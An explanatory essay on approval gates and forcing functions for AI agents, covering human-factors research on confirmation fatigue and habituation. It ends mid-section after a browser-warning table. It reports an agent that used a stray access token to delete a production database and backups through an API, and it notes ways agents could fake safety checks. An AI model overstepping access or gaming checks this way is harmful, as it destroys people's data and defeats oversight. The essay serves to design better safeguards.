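# Forcing functions and approval gates for AI agents: can mandatory verification keep human reviewers engaged?

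## What is a forcing function, and what is an approval gate?

A forcing function is a design constraint that prevents the next step of an activity until a required condition is met. For example, a car will not start without its key. The idea belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines and where they make mistakes, and safety engineers use it where a warning may not be enough.

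An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents have an approval gate, a point where they stop before an action and wait until someone allows it. Like a forcing function, an approval gate blocks the next step, but a single keystroke may be enough to get past it.

### Norman's three kinds

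Designers know the idea mainly from the cognitive scientist Don Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), a revision of his 1988 book. Norman describes four kinds of constraints on how people use objects. Physical constraints rule out an action by shape or mechanism. Cultural constraints rely on convention, semantic constraints on the meaning of the situation, and logical constraints on reasoning, such as working out which switch in a row controls which light from how the lights are laid out. A physical constraint works even when the person isn't thinking, while the other three guide only someone who knows the convention or works out the clue.

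Norman classes forcing functions as an extreme form of physical constraint, in which "failure at one stage prevents the next step from happening". The word "physical" is a little loose, since one of Norman's examples is a message on a computer screen. The book describes three methods borrowed from safety engineering.

An interlock forces operations into their proper order. The usual example is a microwave oven, where opening the door cuts the power at once so that nobody can reach into a running oven. A lock-in prevents people from ending an operation too early. For example, someone who tries to quit a program with unsaved work gets a message asking whether to save it first. Norman now normally saves his work by quitting, waiting for this message, and accepting. A lockout keeps people away from a dangerous place or prevents an event. Many American public buildings have a gate across the stairs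 at ground level, because people fleeing a fire tend to run down past the exit and into the basement, where the fire may trap them.

In each of these cases, a simple mechanism can tell without human judgment whether the condition holds, such as whether a door is shut or a file has unsaved changes. The dead man's switch, which Norman classes as an interlock, is harder to design because its condition is the state of a person. A train driver must hold down a spring-loaded control, and if the driver collapses, the control releases and the train stops. Some operators tied the control down or put a weight on the pedal, so engineers designed versions that require moderate pressure, repeated presses and releases, or replies to queries, to check that the operator is awake as well as present.

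### The seat-belt interlock

The best-known failure of a forcing function was in American cars. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a study that Congress requested, reports that only 9 to 16 percent of drivers wore lap belts in cars from the 1968 to 1971 model years. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first tried a reminder. From January 1972, most new cars had a light and a buzzer that ran for at least a minute if someone in front was unbelted. Drivers silenced the buzzer by buckling the belt once and tucking it behind the seat, or by tying a knot in the belt.

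NHTSA then required an ignition interlock on new cars from August 1973. The engine would start only if the driver was in the seat and the belt was either latched or pulled out more than four inches. On the 1974 models, the belt also had to go on after the person sat down, which was meant to stop people from leaving it tucked away or knotted.

The interlock worked at first. Observers at 138 roadside sites found 59 percent of drivers belted in 1974 cars, against 28 percent in 1973 cars that had only the buzzer. NHTSA's count in 19 cities gave 67 percent against 28. But the Transportation Research Board adds that use then declined as many motorists disconnected the system or found a way around it. Drivers had reasons to be annoyed besides having to wear the belt. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, a newspaper report on later research into the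 same idea, a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could register as an unbelted passenger and stop the car from starting. The bypass button for such cases sometimes failed too. In some cars, drivers could defeat the interlock just by unplugging a connector.

After complaints from the public, Congress barred NHTSA in October 1974 from requiring either an interlock or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The permitted substitute, a brief light and chime, was easy to tolerate but had almost no effect on belt use. When NHTSA tested it in rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 percent of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent in cars with no reminder.

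Even with the tampering, belt use in cars with the interlock was about double that in the previous year's models, and The Day's headline suggests that interlocks can still raise it. But the interlock failed to win acceptance, and there had been a warning of this. The one study that NHTSA had funded beforehand also used rental cars, which people have less reason to tamper with, yet a third of the drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own car. The Transportation Research Board concludes more generally that if a device is intrusive enough for people to defeat it, its real effectiveness may drop to zero, whatever its potential.

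Norman similarly warns designers that forcing functions can be a nuisance in normal use, so many people will deliberately disable them and lose the protection. The designer has to reduce the nuisance while keeping the protection. His example is the basement gate, which is enough of an obstacle to make people notice that they are leaving the ground floor, but too minor a nuisance for anyone to prop it open.

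### One tool call, from proposal to execution

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a program that reads some of that text as instructions and carries them out. Each action the model proposes this way is a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its input, such as a shell command or a change to a file. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next call, repeating this many times in a large task.

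Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because its documentation describes each stage. Suppose a developer asks it to fix a bug. The model changes some code, then proposes the shell command "npm test" to run the project's tests. The computer has not yet run the command.

Claude Code next compares the proposed command with a list of rules written by the developer or the developer's employer. It checks first for a rule that forbids the command, then for one that requires approval, then for one that allows it, and applies the first match. A broad prohibition therefore overrides a narrow permission. The program applies these rules, not the model, so a developer's written instructions to the model can influence what it attempts but not what Claude Code allows. Some commands that only read information, such as listing the files in a folder, run without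 approval.

If no rule decides whether the call can run and the session is in what Anthropic calls Manual mode, the program holds the call and shows the developer an approval prompt. The prompt for this command has a title ("Bash command", after the shell that will run it), the description "Run the test suite", the command itself, a line stating that the command requires approval, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can choose among four answers.

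| Answer | This command | Later actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Runs | The next such command brings up a new prompt |
| Yes, and don't ask again for this command | Runs | Claude Code saves a rule, and matching commands in this project skip the prompt, in future sessions too |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | Runs | A second AI model reviews actions in the developer's place |
| No | Does not run | The agent stops; if the developer typed a reason, it reads the reason and carries on |

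Anthropic limits the second answer to the current session for file changes, but not for shell commands. Developers who build their own agents on the same software can offer finer choices, such as correcting a command before it runs. According to Anthropic, those agents stay paused until they receive an answer, with no time limit.

Three of the four answers let the command run, and two of those also reduce the number of later prompts. Drivers in 1974 had to find the connector and pull it out to switch off the check, whereas here the menu includes that option. This is sensible, since few developers would put up with approving the same test command all afternoon. But it means that the number of prompts people see depends partly on how tired of them they have become.

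Other products put the gate elsewhere. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must ask for permission, for example before it leaves the sandbox. Such an agent can do a lot of work before it has to ask.

The approver does not have to be human, either. OpenAI's Auto-review feature uses a second Codex agent to judge requests to act outside the sandbox. According to Anthropic, interactive terminal sessions in current versions of Claude Code start by default in the auto mode listed in the table. Here, "approval gate" covers all of these arrangements, while "approval prompt" means only the message that presents the decision to a person.

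The industry's shared rules leave it fairly open how involved a person should be. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" with the ability to deny a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "must" marks a requirement. The same document uses "must" for the technical details that accompany each request. A person can also have the ability to deny a tool call without ever looking at it.

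### Habituation, approval fatigue and engagement

People respond less to a stimulus the more often it recurs without consequence. This is called habituation, and it is a normal part of how attention works, even in careful people. A person who moves next to a railway line soon stops noticing most of the trains.

Approval fatigue, a narrower term, is the decline in scrutiny that follows many approval prompts and ends in approval by reflex. Habituation is one likely cause, but reviewers may also stop checking because they face a deadline, or because the last two hundred commands were fine and the next one very probably is too. The observation is older than AI agents. The design researcher Dan Lockton, in *Eight design patterns for errorproofing*, recommends an extra confirmation step to prevent accidental errors, but warns that people who see it too often may learn to "always click OK".

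Engagement here means examining an action closely enough to reject it if it is bad, rather than approving it by reflex. A reviewer can enjoy the task or watch the screen without being engaged in this sense. A high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is disengaged, because when nearly every proposed action is harmless, an attentive reviewer will approve nearly all of them.

The test command from the earlier example, "npm test", runs whatever script the project's files define under that name, and the agent may have edited those files a minute earlier. A developer who knows this and has looked at the edit can refuse if it looks wrong, while another developer might press Enter just because the box is familiar. If both answer "Yes", the program records the two approvals identically.

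A gate can make an agent wait for a person. It is much less clear whether designers can build one that opens only after the person has examined the action, and that people will still tolerate and take seriously at the hundredth prompt of the day.

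## Is an approval prompt a forcing function?

An approval prompt meets Norman's definition of a forcing function in a narrow sense, because the tool call waits until someone answers. But the prompt checks only that a person pressed a key. A microwave's interlock checks that the door is shut, which is what keeps hands out of the running oven. An approval prompt protects against unsafe actions only if the person looks at the action and judges it correctly, and a program can't tell from a keystroke whether they did.

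An interlock therefore forces a condition to be met, while a prompt forces only a response and leaves the judgment optional. This difference matters most when people are careless. An inattentive cook still can't run the oven with the door open, but an inattentive developer can approve every action all day. The gate would then be working as designed, with a miss rate (the share of dangerous actions that get through) of 100 percent. Even the dead man's switch, the closest of Norman's examples to an approval prompt, could be cheated only by putting a weight on the pedal, whereas a reviewer can cheat a prompt with the same keystroke used to answer it properly.

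Norman's lock-in for unsaved work is also only a dialog box, but accepting it without thinking is safe because the person keeps the work. Accepting an agent's proposal without thinking runs the command, even if the command is harmful.

### Norman and Raskin on confirmation

In a chapter on error, Norman calls requests for confirmation "usually ill-timed", because they arrive just after a person has asked for something and is sure of wanting it. He retells a standard joke in which someone tells a computer to delete "my most important file", confirms twice, and only then says "Oh. Damn." Norman explains that people at this point are thinking about the action, deleting, and hardly at all about the object being deleted.

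Norman would rather make the object being acted on more prominent, for example by enlarging the window that is about to close or changing its color, and make the action reversible. If someone closes a document and chooses not to save it, the program could secretly keep the contents and offer to restore them next time. If an action is irreversible, Norman advises making it harder to do.

*The Humane Interface* (Raskin, 2000) objects to confirmations because responding to them becomes a habit. It draws on research into how people stop giving conscious thought to a task they repeat, until its steps merge into a single action. *Users* (2013), a set of University of Waterloo lecture notes on the book, concludes that any confirmation with a fixed response soon becomes useless. The notes add that people can't interrupt a sequence lasting less than a second or two once they have started it. Pressing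 "delete" and then "OK" takes about that long, so a practiced user presses "OK" as part of the delete command.

Changing the question a little each time could prevent a habit from forming. According to Brown University's *Jef Raskin The Humane Interface*, another set of notes on the book, this would work but would also annoy people and distract them from what they were doing. Raskin preferred to give people an easy way to undo their actions.

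Norman's objection is somewhat weaker when an agent proposes the action, because the developer reviewing it didn't give the command and may not have made up their mind about it. But the developer did set the task and wants it finished, which is already a reason to say yes. Raskin's objection applies almost unchanged. The habit is now to press Enter when a box appears, rather than to click "OK" after "delete", and the answer is nearly always the same.

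### Slips and mistakes

Norman calls an error a slip when the person means to do one thing but does another, and a mistake when the goal or plan itself is wrong. Confirmations affect slips and mistakes differently.

Norman's example of a slip is a writer who means to type a capital W but holds down Command instead of Shift, triggering the shortcut for closing a window. A confirmation box appears. The writer was expecting a letter, so they notice the error at once and cancel. In a second example, the writer has finished with a page of notes and decides to close it, forgetting that a different window is active. The same kind of box appears, but this time the writer expected it, so they accept it unread, decline to save, and lose their work. Norman treats this case as a mixture of a slip (forgetting which window is active) and a mistake (accepting the box unread). Norman concludes that warnings,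 including the message about unsaved work, are "surprisingly ineffective against mistakes".

Surprise saved the writer in the first case, but not every slip causes surprise. Salon's *Undo me!* (2000), an article on Raskin's book, describes one that didn't. Its author was taking the minutes of a board meeting on a Palm Pilot, a handheld computer, when a colleague asked for a copy. The author opened the menu to choose "Beam Memo" but hit "Delete Memo" by accident, and a confirmation box appeared. Expecting a question about beaming, the author read the box as one, clicked "OK", and lost the minutes.

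The clearest case of a mistake that passed a confirmation prompt is the false missile alert in Hawaii on January 13, 2018. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) sets out the findings for the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency started an unannounced drill by playing a recording to the officers on duty. The recording began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but it also included the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer later reported hearing only that sentence. The officer picked the template for a live alert, and the software asked, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" Someone who believed missiles were coming would have no reason to say no, and the officer clicked "yes". The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same systems.

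The investigators had been unable to interview the officer, so they could not fully assess this account. If it is true, the error was a mistake, as UXmatters (2020) also classifies it, and the officer would have given the same answer to a second or third "Are you sure?" The software also left plenty of room for slips, because its question had the same wording for tests and live alerts and it didn't show the officer the text of the message again.

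An agent's dangerous errors tend to be mistakes in planning. It rarely slips in execution, but it can misunderstand the task and then carry out a bad plan accurately. Asking the agent whether it is sure would help no more than asking the officer in Hawaii did. An approval prompt at least gives the decision to someone else, who may not share the misunderstanding.

### One database, five designs

Suppose an agent cleaning up a company's storage finds a large database, mistakes it for a leftover test copy, and proposes to delete it. The database is actually the production database, which the company's live service depends on.

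Something similar happened on April 24, 2026 to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the programming agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the environment where developers test changes. The cloud company Railway hosted the database and gives its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine. It then sent a deletion command directly to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service instructions, and Railway's system carried it out immediately.

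How much would each of five designs have helped the company with the untidy storage?

A yes/no prompt forces only a keystroke, so a careless reviewer can still approve the action that causes the entire loss. Even a careful reviewer could struggle if the prompt shows only the raw command. In the PocketOS case, the command identified the storage volume by a code beginning "3d2c42fb", and nothing in it showed that the volume was in production. Each prompt takes a second or two to answer and strengthens the habit of pressing Enter.

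A stricter design makes the reviewer type the database's name before deleting it. This forces attention, but mainly to spelling. In the *A List Apart* article *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, Raskin's son Aza discusses the game *Guild Wars*, where players had to type a character's name to delete it. He argues that people concentrate on the unfamiliar typing task and forget to ask whether they want the deletion. He also finds such steps annoying and slow, but concedes that this matters little for something as rare as deleting a character. Deleting a production database should be rarer still. Typing the name could help a reviewer who thinks the database is a test copy and then has to spell out "production", but it would do little for one who pastes in a code beginning "3d2c42fb". And if the service checks only that the text is correct, the agent can supply it without the reviewer.

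An interlock would block the deletion until software had verified a backup. If a careless reviewer then approves the deletion, the company still has a copy of its data, but it doesn't have a working service and may lose whatever customers entered after the backup. Much of the protection depends on how the software verifies the backup. At PocketOS the deletion extended to the backups, which then looked unavailable to the customer. An interlock that checked only whether a backup existed could well have found one just before the deletion and allowed it to go ahead. A useful test would restore the backup somewhere and check that the deletion can't reach it. That takes storage, computing time and engineering work, and it delays legitimate deletions whenever the backup system is out of order.

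The company could instead give the agent no credential that allows deletion. This lockout leaves the reviewer no deletion to approve, so carelessness at the prompt can't cause the loss, though someone could still cause it by carelessly letting the agent read a file that contains a stronger token. Railway offered tokens limited to one project or one environment, and a token for staging alone should not have reached a production database. But the token on the PocketOS machine gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path produced too broad a token. A real lockout also means that a person has to do every legitimate deletion by hand, which tempts people to give out the broad token after all.

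The last design accepts the command but delays the deletion so that people can undo it. Railway already had a 48-hour delay for deletions made by hand through its website. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* presents this grace period as protection against accidental deletion. The agent bypassed it by using the API. Railway had recovered the data by April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway also extended the delay to the API so that "an overeager agent can't wipe out data in a single round-trip", as its announcement *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) puts it.

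The delay requires no effort from the reviewer. It works like a lockout, because for two days nobody can cause permanent loss with a single command. A careless reviewer can still approve a deletion that causes an outage, and the loss becomes permanent if nobody notices in time. A customer's request on Railway's support forum (egartei5, *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*) shows how this might happen. The customer had accidentally deleted a database service, then rebuilt it and reattached the old volume, which brought the website back online. But the volume was still due for permanent deletion on August 12. An automated reply said the cancellation link was in an e-mail to the account's administrator. This customer knew about the deadline, but someone who saw only a working website might not have.

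Undo also takes up storage, and it delays deletion for people who have good reason to want their data gone. It may also encourage people to take risks, as *Alas I am Undone* (Dix, Mancini and Levialdi, 1996) argues, which is fine only as long as undo always works. Programs often implement it inconsistently. The Palm Pilot could undo edits to the text of a memo but not the deletion of the memo, and the PocketOS agent used the one route where Railway had no undo. Some actions cannot be undone. In Hawaii, canceling the alert stopped its retransmission but could not recall the message from phones that had already shown it.

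For a production database, a delay combined with narrow credentials protects the company better than either kind of prompt. The delay and the credentials work even when the reviewer isn't thinking, and they don't use attention the reviewer may need for other decisions.

### The case for the prompt

Confirmations sometimes prevent mistakes, so the critics who would do away with them altogether go too far. Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, calls them "completely ineffective" and says he has never seen anyone click "No" with relief. But the writer in Norman's first example cancels because of the box. One reader who commented on the A List Apart article had just deleted a phone contact by scrolling one option too far. The phone offered no warning or undo, and the reader would gladly have settled for a warning. In his Artima blog post *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (2005),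 the programmer Guido van Rossum accepts that annoying confirmations are common but sees several arguments against the extreme form of Raskin's view.

The case for an approval prompt is stronger with agents, because it pauses a process that otherwise runs faster than anyone can follow. The PocketOS database was deleted in nine seconds, so even an attentive developer would have needed luck to intervene. If a prompt holds the command, someone who happens to be paying attention has as long as they need to stop it.

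The prompt can also record who approved what and when, which helps investigators, and it makes a particular person responsible. Perhaps people read more carefully when they know they will have to answer for a deletion. But responsibility can fall on someone whom the design did little to help. UXmatters reports that the Hawaii officer lost their job, yet according to Wiley, the most important missing safeguard was a procedure to stop one person from sending a missile alert by mistake.

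The best argument for the prompt is that it can bring in a fresh reviewer. The other officers in the Hawaii watch center had heard the word "exercise" and knew there was no missile. If the software had required one of them to agree, the alert probably would not have gone out. The agency later required two officers to validate every alert and test. Norman describes a similar practice in aviation, where one person reads out a checklist item, another carries it out, and the first confirms it was done properly.

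Strictly speaking, a rule of this kind forces two responses instead of one. It helps because the second person may know something the first doesn't. Developers approving an agent's actions are often in this position. Abdelwahab points out that an agent may not distinguish staging from production, but the developer probably knows which database the business depends on and could stop the deletion after one glance at its name. The advantage disappears if the developer reads only the agent's description, such as "remove unused test volume", because that description already contains the agent's mistake. It also weakens if the developer is tired after hours of approving commands.

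### When the idea transfers

Norman's idea transfers to an approval gate when software can test the condition that makes an action safe, without relying on a person's judgment. For example, it can test whether a backup restores, a payment is under a limit, or an e-mail is going to someone outside the company. Norman recommends such "sensibility checks". Suppose someone who wants to send 1,000 dollars to Korea enters the equivalent in won, about a million, in the dollar field. The bank's system could compare the amount with the customer's usual transfers and query it. Similarly, a storage service could refuse to delete a database that had answered requests within the last hour. These checks can also be used to determine when to involve a person, so that reviewers are asked only about unusual actions.

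The test also has to be hard to pass unless the real condition is met. Drivers in the 1970s silenced the seat-belt buzzer by tucking the belt behind the seat. An agent trying to finish its task could pass a crude check for a backup by creating an empty file, or get around a lockout by using a token someone left on the disk. The check should therefore be in a part of the system that the agent can't alter, and it has to cover every route to the action, including old, forgotten APIs.

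People must also be willing to leave the gate on. A company that deletes a production database twice a year can wait an hour each time for a trial restore. If it imposed the same wait on every temporary file, its developers would soon find a way to disable the gate, as drivers disabled seat-belt interlocks by unplugging a connector under the seat.

Many decisions reviewers make don't meet the first of these requirements. No program can test for certain whether a change to the code is what the customer had in mind, or whether a reply to a complaint will make things worse. If such an action also can't be undone, a person's judgment may be the only safeguard. An approval prompt can't force the person to use that judgment, so the protection depends on whether they still read the prompt.

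## Why do people stop reading repeated prompts?

Habituation is one of several reasons developers stop reading approval prompts. Dangerous actions may also be so rare that developers read hundreds of prompts without finding anything wrong. They may trust the agent too much, which researchers call automation complacency, or they may have reasonably decided that reading takes more time than it saves.

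These causes often occur together, but they call for different remedies. Redesigning the box may help a developer who no longer notices it, but it gives someone who has decided that reading isn't worthwhile no reason to start. Most of the evidence comes from research on security warnings, though hospitals have a similar problem called alert fatigue.

### Habituation

Habituation weakens a person's response to a repeated stimulus before they make any decision about it. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues describe a standard theory of how this happens in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. The brain forms a model of a stimulus when the person first sees it, then unconsciously compares later stimuli with that model. If they seem to match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to what is on the screen. This could explain how someone can look at a familiar prompt and miss that the command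 in it has changed.

Anderson, Vance and colleagues observed the process with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply as people saw the same warnings again, and fell less for pictures of ordinary software. The researchers conclude that laziness and carelessness are not to blame. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports another fMRI experiment, which found a large drop after only the second exposure.

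People need less effort to recognize a warning they have already understood, so less brain activity doesn't have to mean worse decisions. It also matters whether attention comes back after a rest. Vance and colleagues therefore followed people for longer, first in a scanner and then on their own phones.

In the scanner study, an eye tracker recorded where 15 people looked on five consecutive days. Each day they saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the rest varied, for example by having a red background or jiggling as they appeared. The researchers also added new pictures every day to separate habituation from tiredness.

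People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 places per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline, and the scans showed no significant recovery on the last day. People habituated more slowly to the warnings that changed, but their attention to these warnings did not recover better overnight.

To measure what people did, the researchers in the phone study built an app store, told 102 students that someone else ran it, and had them install and rank three apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time, or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

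Two groups of students began by rejecting 87 percent of risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55 percent, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76 percent. The students had seen fewer than five warnings a day on average.

This is good evidence for habituation, because it makes some other explanations less likely. More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so rarity doesn't explain why the students missed them. The students also still cared about the permissions. At the end, they rated their concern about the risky ones at 6 out of 7 on average. Some may have relaxed because nothing bad happened after they installed a risky app, but that would have been equally true in both groups, so it doesn't explain why the look of the warning made a difference of 21 percentage points.

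But the changing design only slowed the decline. A drop of 11 points in three weeks is a lot for people who see five warnings a day, and a developer supervising an agent can easily see that many prompts in a few minutes. This study doesn't show whether the benefit would last for months or whether people would come to ignore the variation too.

People also bring habits from other software. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested this in a field experiment, *Trained to accept?*, by showing 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent dialog in 12 versions that differed in wording and presentation. Polite requests, and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary, made people less likely to consent. People were more likely to accept when the dialog looked more like an end-user license agreement, the long legal text that many programs require users to accept.

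Böhme and Köpsell argue that compulsory agreements had trained people to accept such dialogs blindly. Consenting isn't necessarily an error, so the experiment can't show how many people made a bad choice. But it does suggest that a developer can already be habituated to an approval prompt the first time they see it, if it looks like every other box with an "OK" button.

In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found the same kind of carry-over from everyday notifications to security warnings, and it depended on how similar the two looked. This is a reason not to use the same approval box for every agent action. If the prompt for deleting a database looks like the prompt for running tests, a developer who has approved tests all afternoon may approve the deletion without reading the prompt.

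### Making people use the important field

A designer can go further than changing a dialog's appearance by blocking the dangerous button until the person has done something with the important information. This is the closest security research has come to testing a forcing function against habituation.

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) paid online workers to answer as many copies of a dialog as they could in five minutes. For the first half of that time, one field in the dialog showed only a count of the copies the worker had dismissed, and "Yes" was the only available answer. Then the field changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. Workers who noticed it could stop at once and still receive full pay.

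Only 14 percent of workers who saw a plain dialog responded to the instruction the first time it appeared, and about six in ten never did. Putting the field in yellow on black made almost no difference, as 15 percent responded the first time. The other designs disabled "Yes" either for a few seconds while an animation drew attention to the field, or until the worker swiped the mouse across the text or retyped it. Between 44 and 74 percent responded the first time with these designs, and retyping worked best.

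The comparison isn't perfect, because people with the plain dialog could click faster and so saw many more copies. But the researchers also ran a shorter version in which workers with the plain dialog saw only 22 copies, about as many as the others, and 13 percent responded. Workers with the slower dialogs were also probably more annoyed, which could skew the comparison by giving them more reason to look for a way out.

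*Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by the same team (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues), varied the amount of repetition. With a plain dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. It also reduced the share with some of the designs that delayed people, but made no difference with the two designs that forced people to interact with the changed text. People can look elsewhere during a delay, but it is hard to retype a line of text without looking at it.

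People can look at text without judging it, and the instruction in these experiments required almost no judgment. An earlier experiment in *Your Attention Please* involved something closer to a real decision. People who thought they were reviewing online games saw what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install a Microsoft plugin. For some of them, the publisher's name was spelled "Miicr0s0ft".

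With the plain dialog, 61 percent of people installed the plugin when the publisher was suspicious and 63 percent when it was genuine. When people had to retype the publisher's name, 32 percent installed the suspicious version and 60 percent installed the genuine one. So the extra step made people more selective, not just less willing to install things.

The result partly answers Aza Raskin's objection that people who have to type a name will think only about the typing. Here the spelling was the sign of danger, so people needed to pay attention to it. But reading the name did not always prevent the wrong decision. Of the 31 people who retyped "Miicr0s0ft" and installed the plugin anyway, 23 could correctly identify the publisher afterward. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the odd name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

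Longer delays have a different problem, because they can reduce approvals without helping people tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. In another of the team's experiments, a game asked for extra permissions, and people had to wait either five or ten seconds before they could agree. The longer wait reduced approvals of the harmless request about as much as approvals of the dangerous one.

All of these designs slow people down. Workers took a median of 37 seconds to complete their first swipe and less than five once they had learned how, but swiping still added three or four seconds to each dialog. That delay is acceptable for an occasional installation but quite long for every command an agent runs. The habituation tests lasted only minutes, so they can't show whether people would still be reading what they retype after a month.

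### When danger is rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears, even if each picture they search is new. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005) by asking people to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images, a task a little like screening luggage. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one image in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

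The researchers found that people adjusted how long they searched. Someone who keeps finding nothing starts to answer "no" sooner, and eventually gives up before they have looked long enough to find a tool. They still search each image, but they have come to expect it to be empty.

This differs from habituation because people still missed the tools even though the images kept changing, so a new color or animation on the prompt probably won't help much. The remedy is to increase the share of reviewed actions that are dangerous. A company can do this by letting software approve the safe ones, or by mixing in planted tests, which are known bad actions that never take effect.

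Reading a shell command isn't like searching an X-ray, so it is uncertain how well the numbers transfer. A single suspicious word may stand out more than a half-hidden tool. But for many developers, dangerous actions are probably much rarer than one in a hundred, and the effect grew as the tools became rarer. The effect also means that improving an agent can make its reviewers worse. If a new version makes a tenth as many dangerous proposals, reviewers may miss a larger share of them, which would cancel some of the gain.

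### Complacency

Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it usually works. It overlaps with low prevalence, since a reliable agent makes few errors, but complacency comes from the reviewer's trust in the agent, often combined with having other work to do.

The classic experiment is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). People carried out several flight-simulation tasks at once, while an automated system handled one of them and sometimes failed. They caught fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. This held even when the constant level was low, so the rarity of failures can't be the whole explanation. When monitoring the system was their only task, people didn't become complacent.

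A developer using an agent is like the person with several tasks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same person must pursue their own goal with the agent and supervise it. They describe shortcuts that experienced developers take, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also argue that long use of automation erodes the skills people need for supervision.

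This position paper relies on other people's studies, some of which concern chatbots or older kinds of automation. Its argument about divided attention is the more convincing part because it follows directly from how people use these agents. A developer who approves commands in one window while writing code in another has a reason to look away however the prompt is designed.

If complacency is the cause, reviewers need time without competing work, and evidence that doesn't come from the agent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and adding pauses at important points. Telling people to trust the agent less is unlikely to have a lasting effect, because their trust will grow again with every harmless action it takes. Some of that trust is deserved. It is sensible for a developer to check a reliable agent less than an unreliable one, and this becomes complacency only if they check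 less than the remaining risk requires.

### Is reading worth the time?

The computer scientist Cormac Herley argues in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are often being rational, because the advice protects a few of them from harm but requires effort from all of them. Herley calculates that if people spent even a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), their time would be worth about a hundred times all the losses from phishing.

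The same reasoning applies to approval prompts. If 1 prompt in 500 is dangerous and each prompt takes 10 seconds to read, someone who reads them all spends about 83 minutes, on average, for each dangerous action they find.

Ten seconds may be too low. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had volunteers judge actions proposed by an agent. The volunteers took a median of 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt and 38.6 seconds when the prompt included a full log of earlier steps. At those speeds, 500 prompts would take about 2 hours 16 minutes without the log and 5 hours 22 minutes with it. A developer who knows the project would probably be quicker than a volunteer new to the task.

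Whether this is too much depends on what the dangerous action would cost. Reading is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

where p is the prevalence of dangerous actions, d is the chance that reading one leads the person to stop it, L is the loss it would cause, and c is the cost of reading one prompt. With the figures above and a reader who never misses anything, reading pays only if the average loss is worth more than 83 minutes of the reader's time. If the reader catches only half of the dangerous actions, the threshold doubles to 167 minutes.

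A developer who skips prompts about small edits is probably right to do so, because undoing a bad edit takes much less time than reading every prompt. Skipping a prompt about an action that could destroy a production database would be foolish, because the loss would be far greater. But when all prompts look the same, the developer can't tell which kind one is before deciding whether to read it. A developer with a deadline may also spend all the reading time while the company and its customers bear most of the damage, so skipping can make sense for the developer and still be bad for everyone else.

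Herley's argument explains why careful people might stop reading, but not all of the experimental results. The students in the phone study faced the same risks and the same amount of text whether or not their warnings changed color. If they had only been weighing the risk against the effort of reading, the color shouldn't have mattered. It is also unlikely that anyone does this calculation at the prompt. More plausibly, people form a rough impression over many prompts that reading is never useful. Once they stop reading, they don't see the evidence that would correct that impression.

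### Browser warnings that people heeded

People don't ignore every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million real warnings, counting how often they clicked through (dismissed the warning and continued to the site). The warnings concerned malware (harmful software), phishing, or the certificates a browser uses to confirm that it has a secure connection to the right website.

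| Warning | Firefox: clicked through | Chrome: clicked through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

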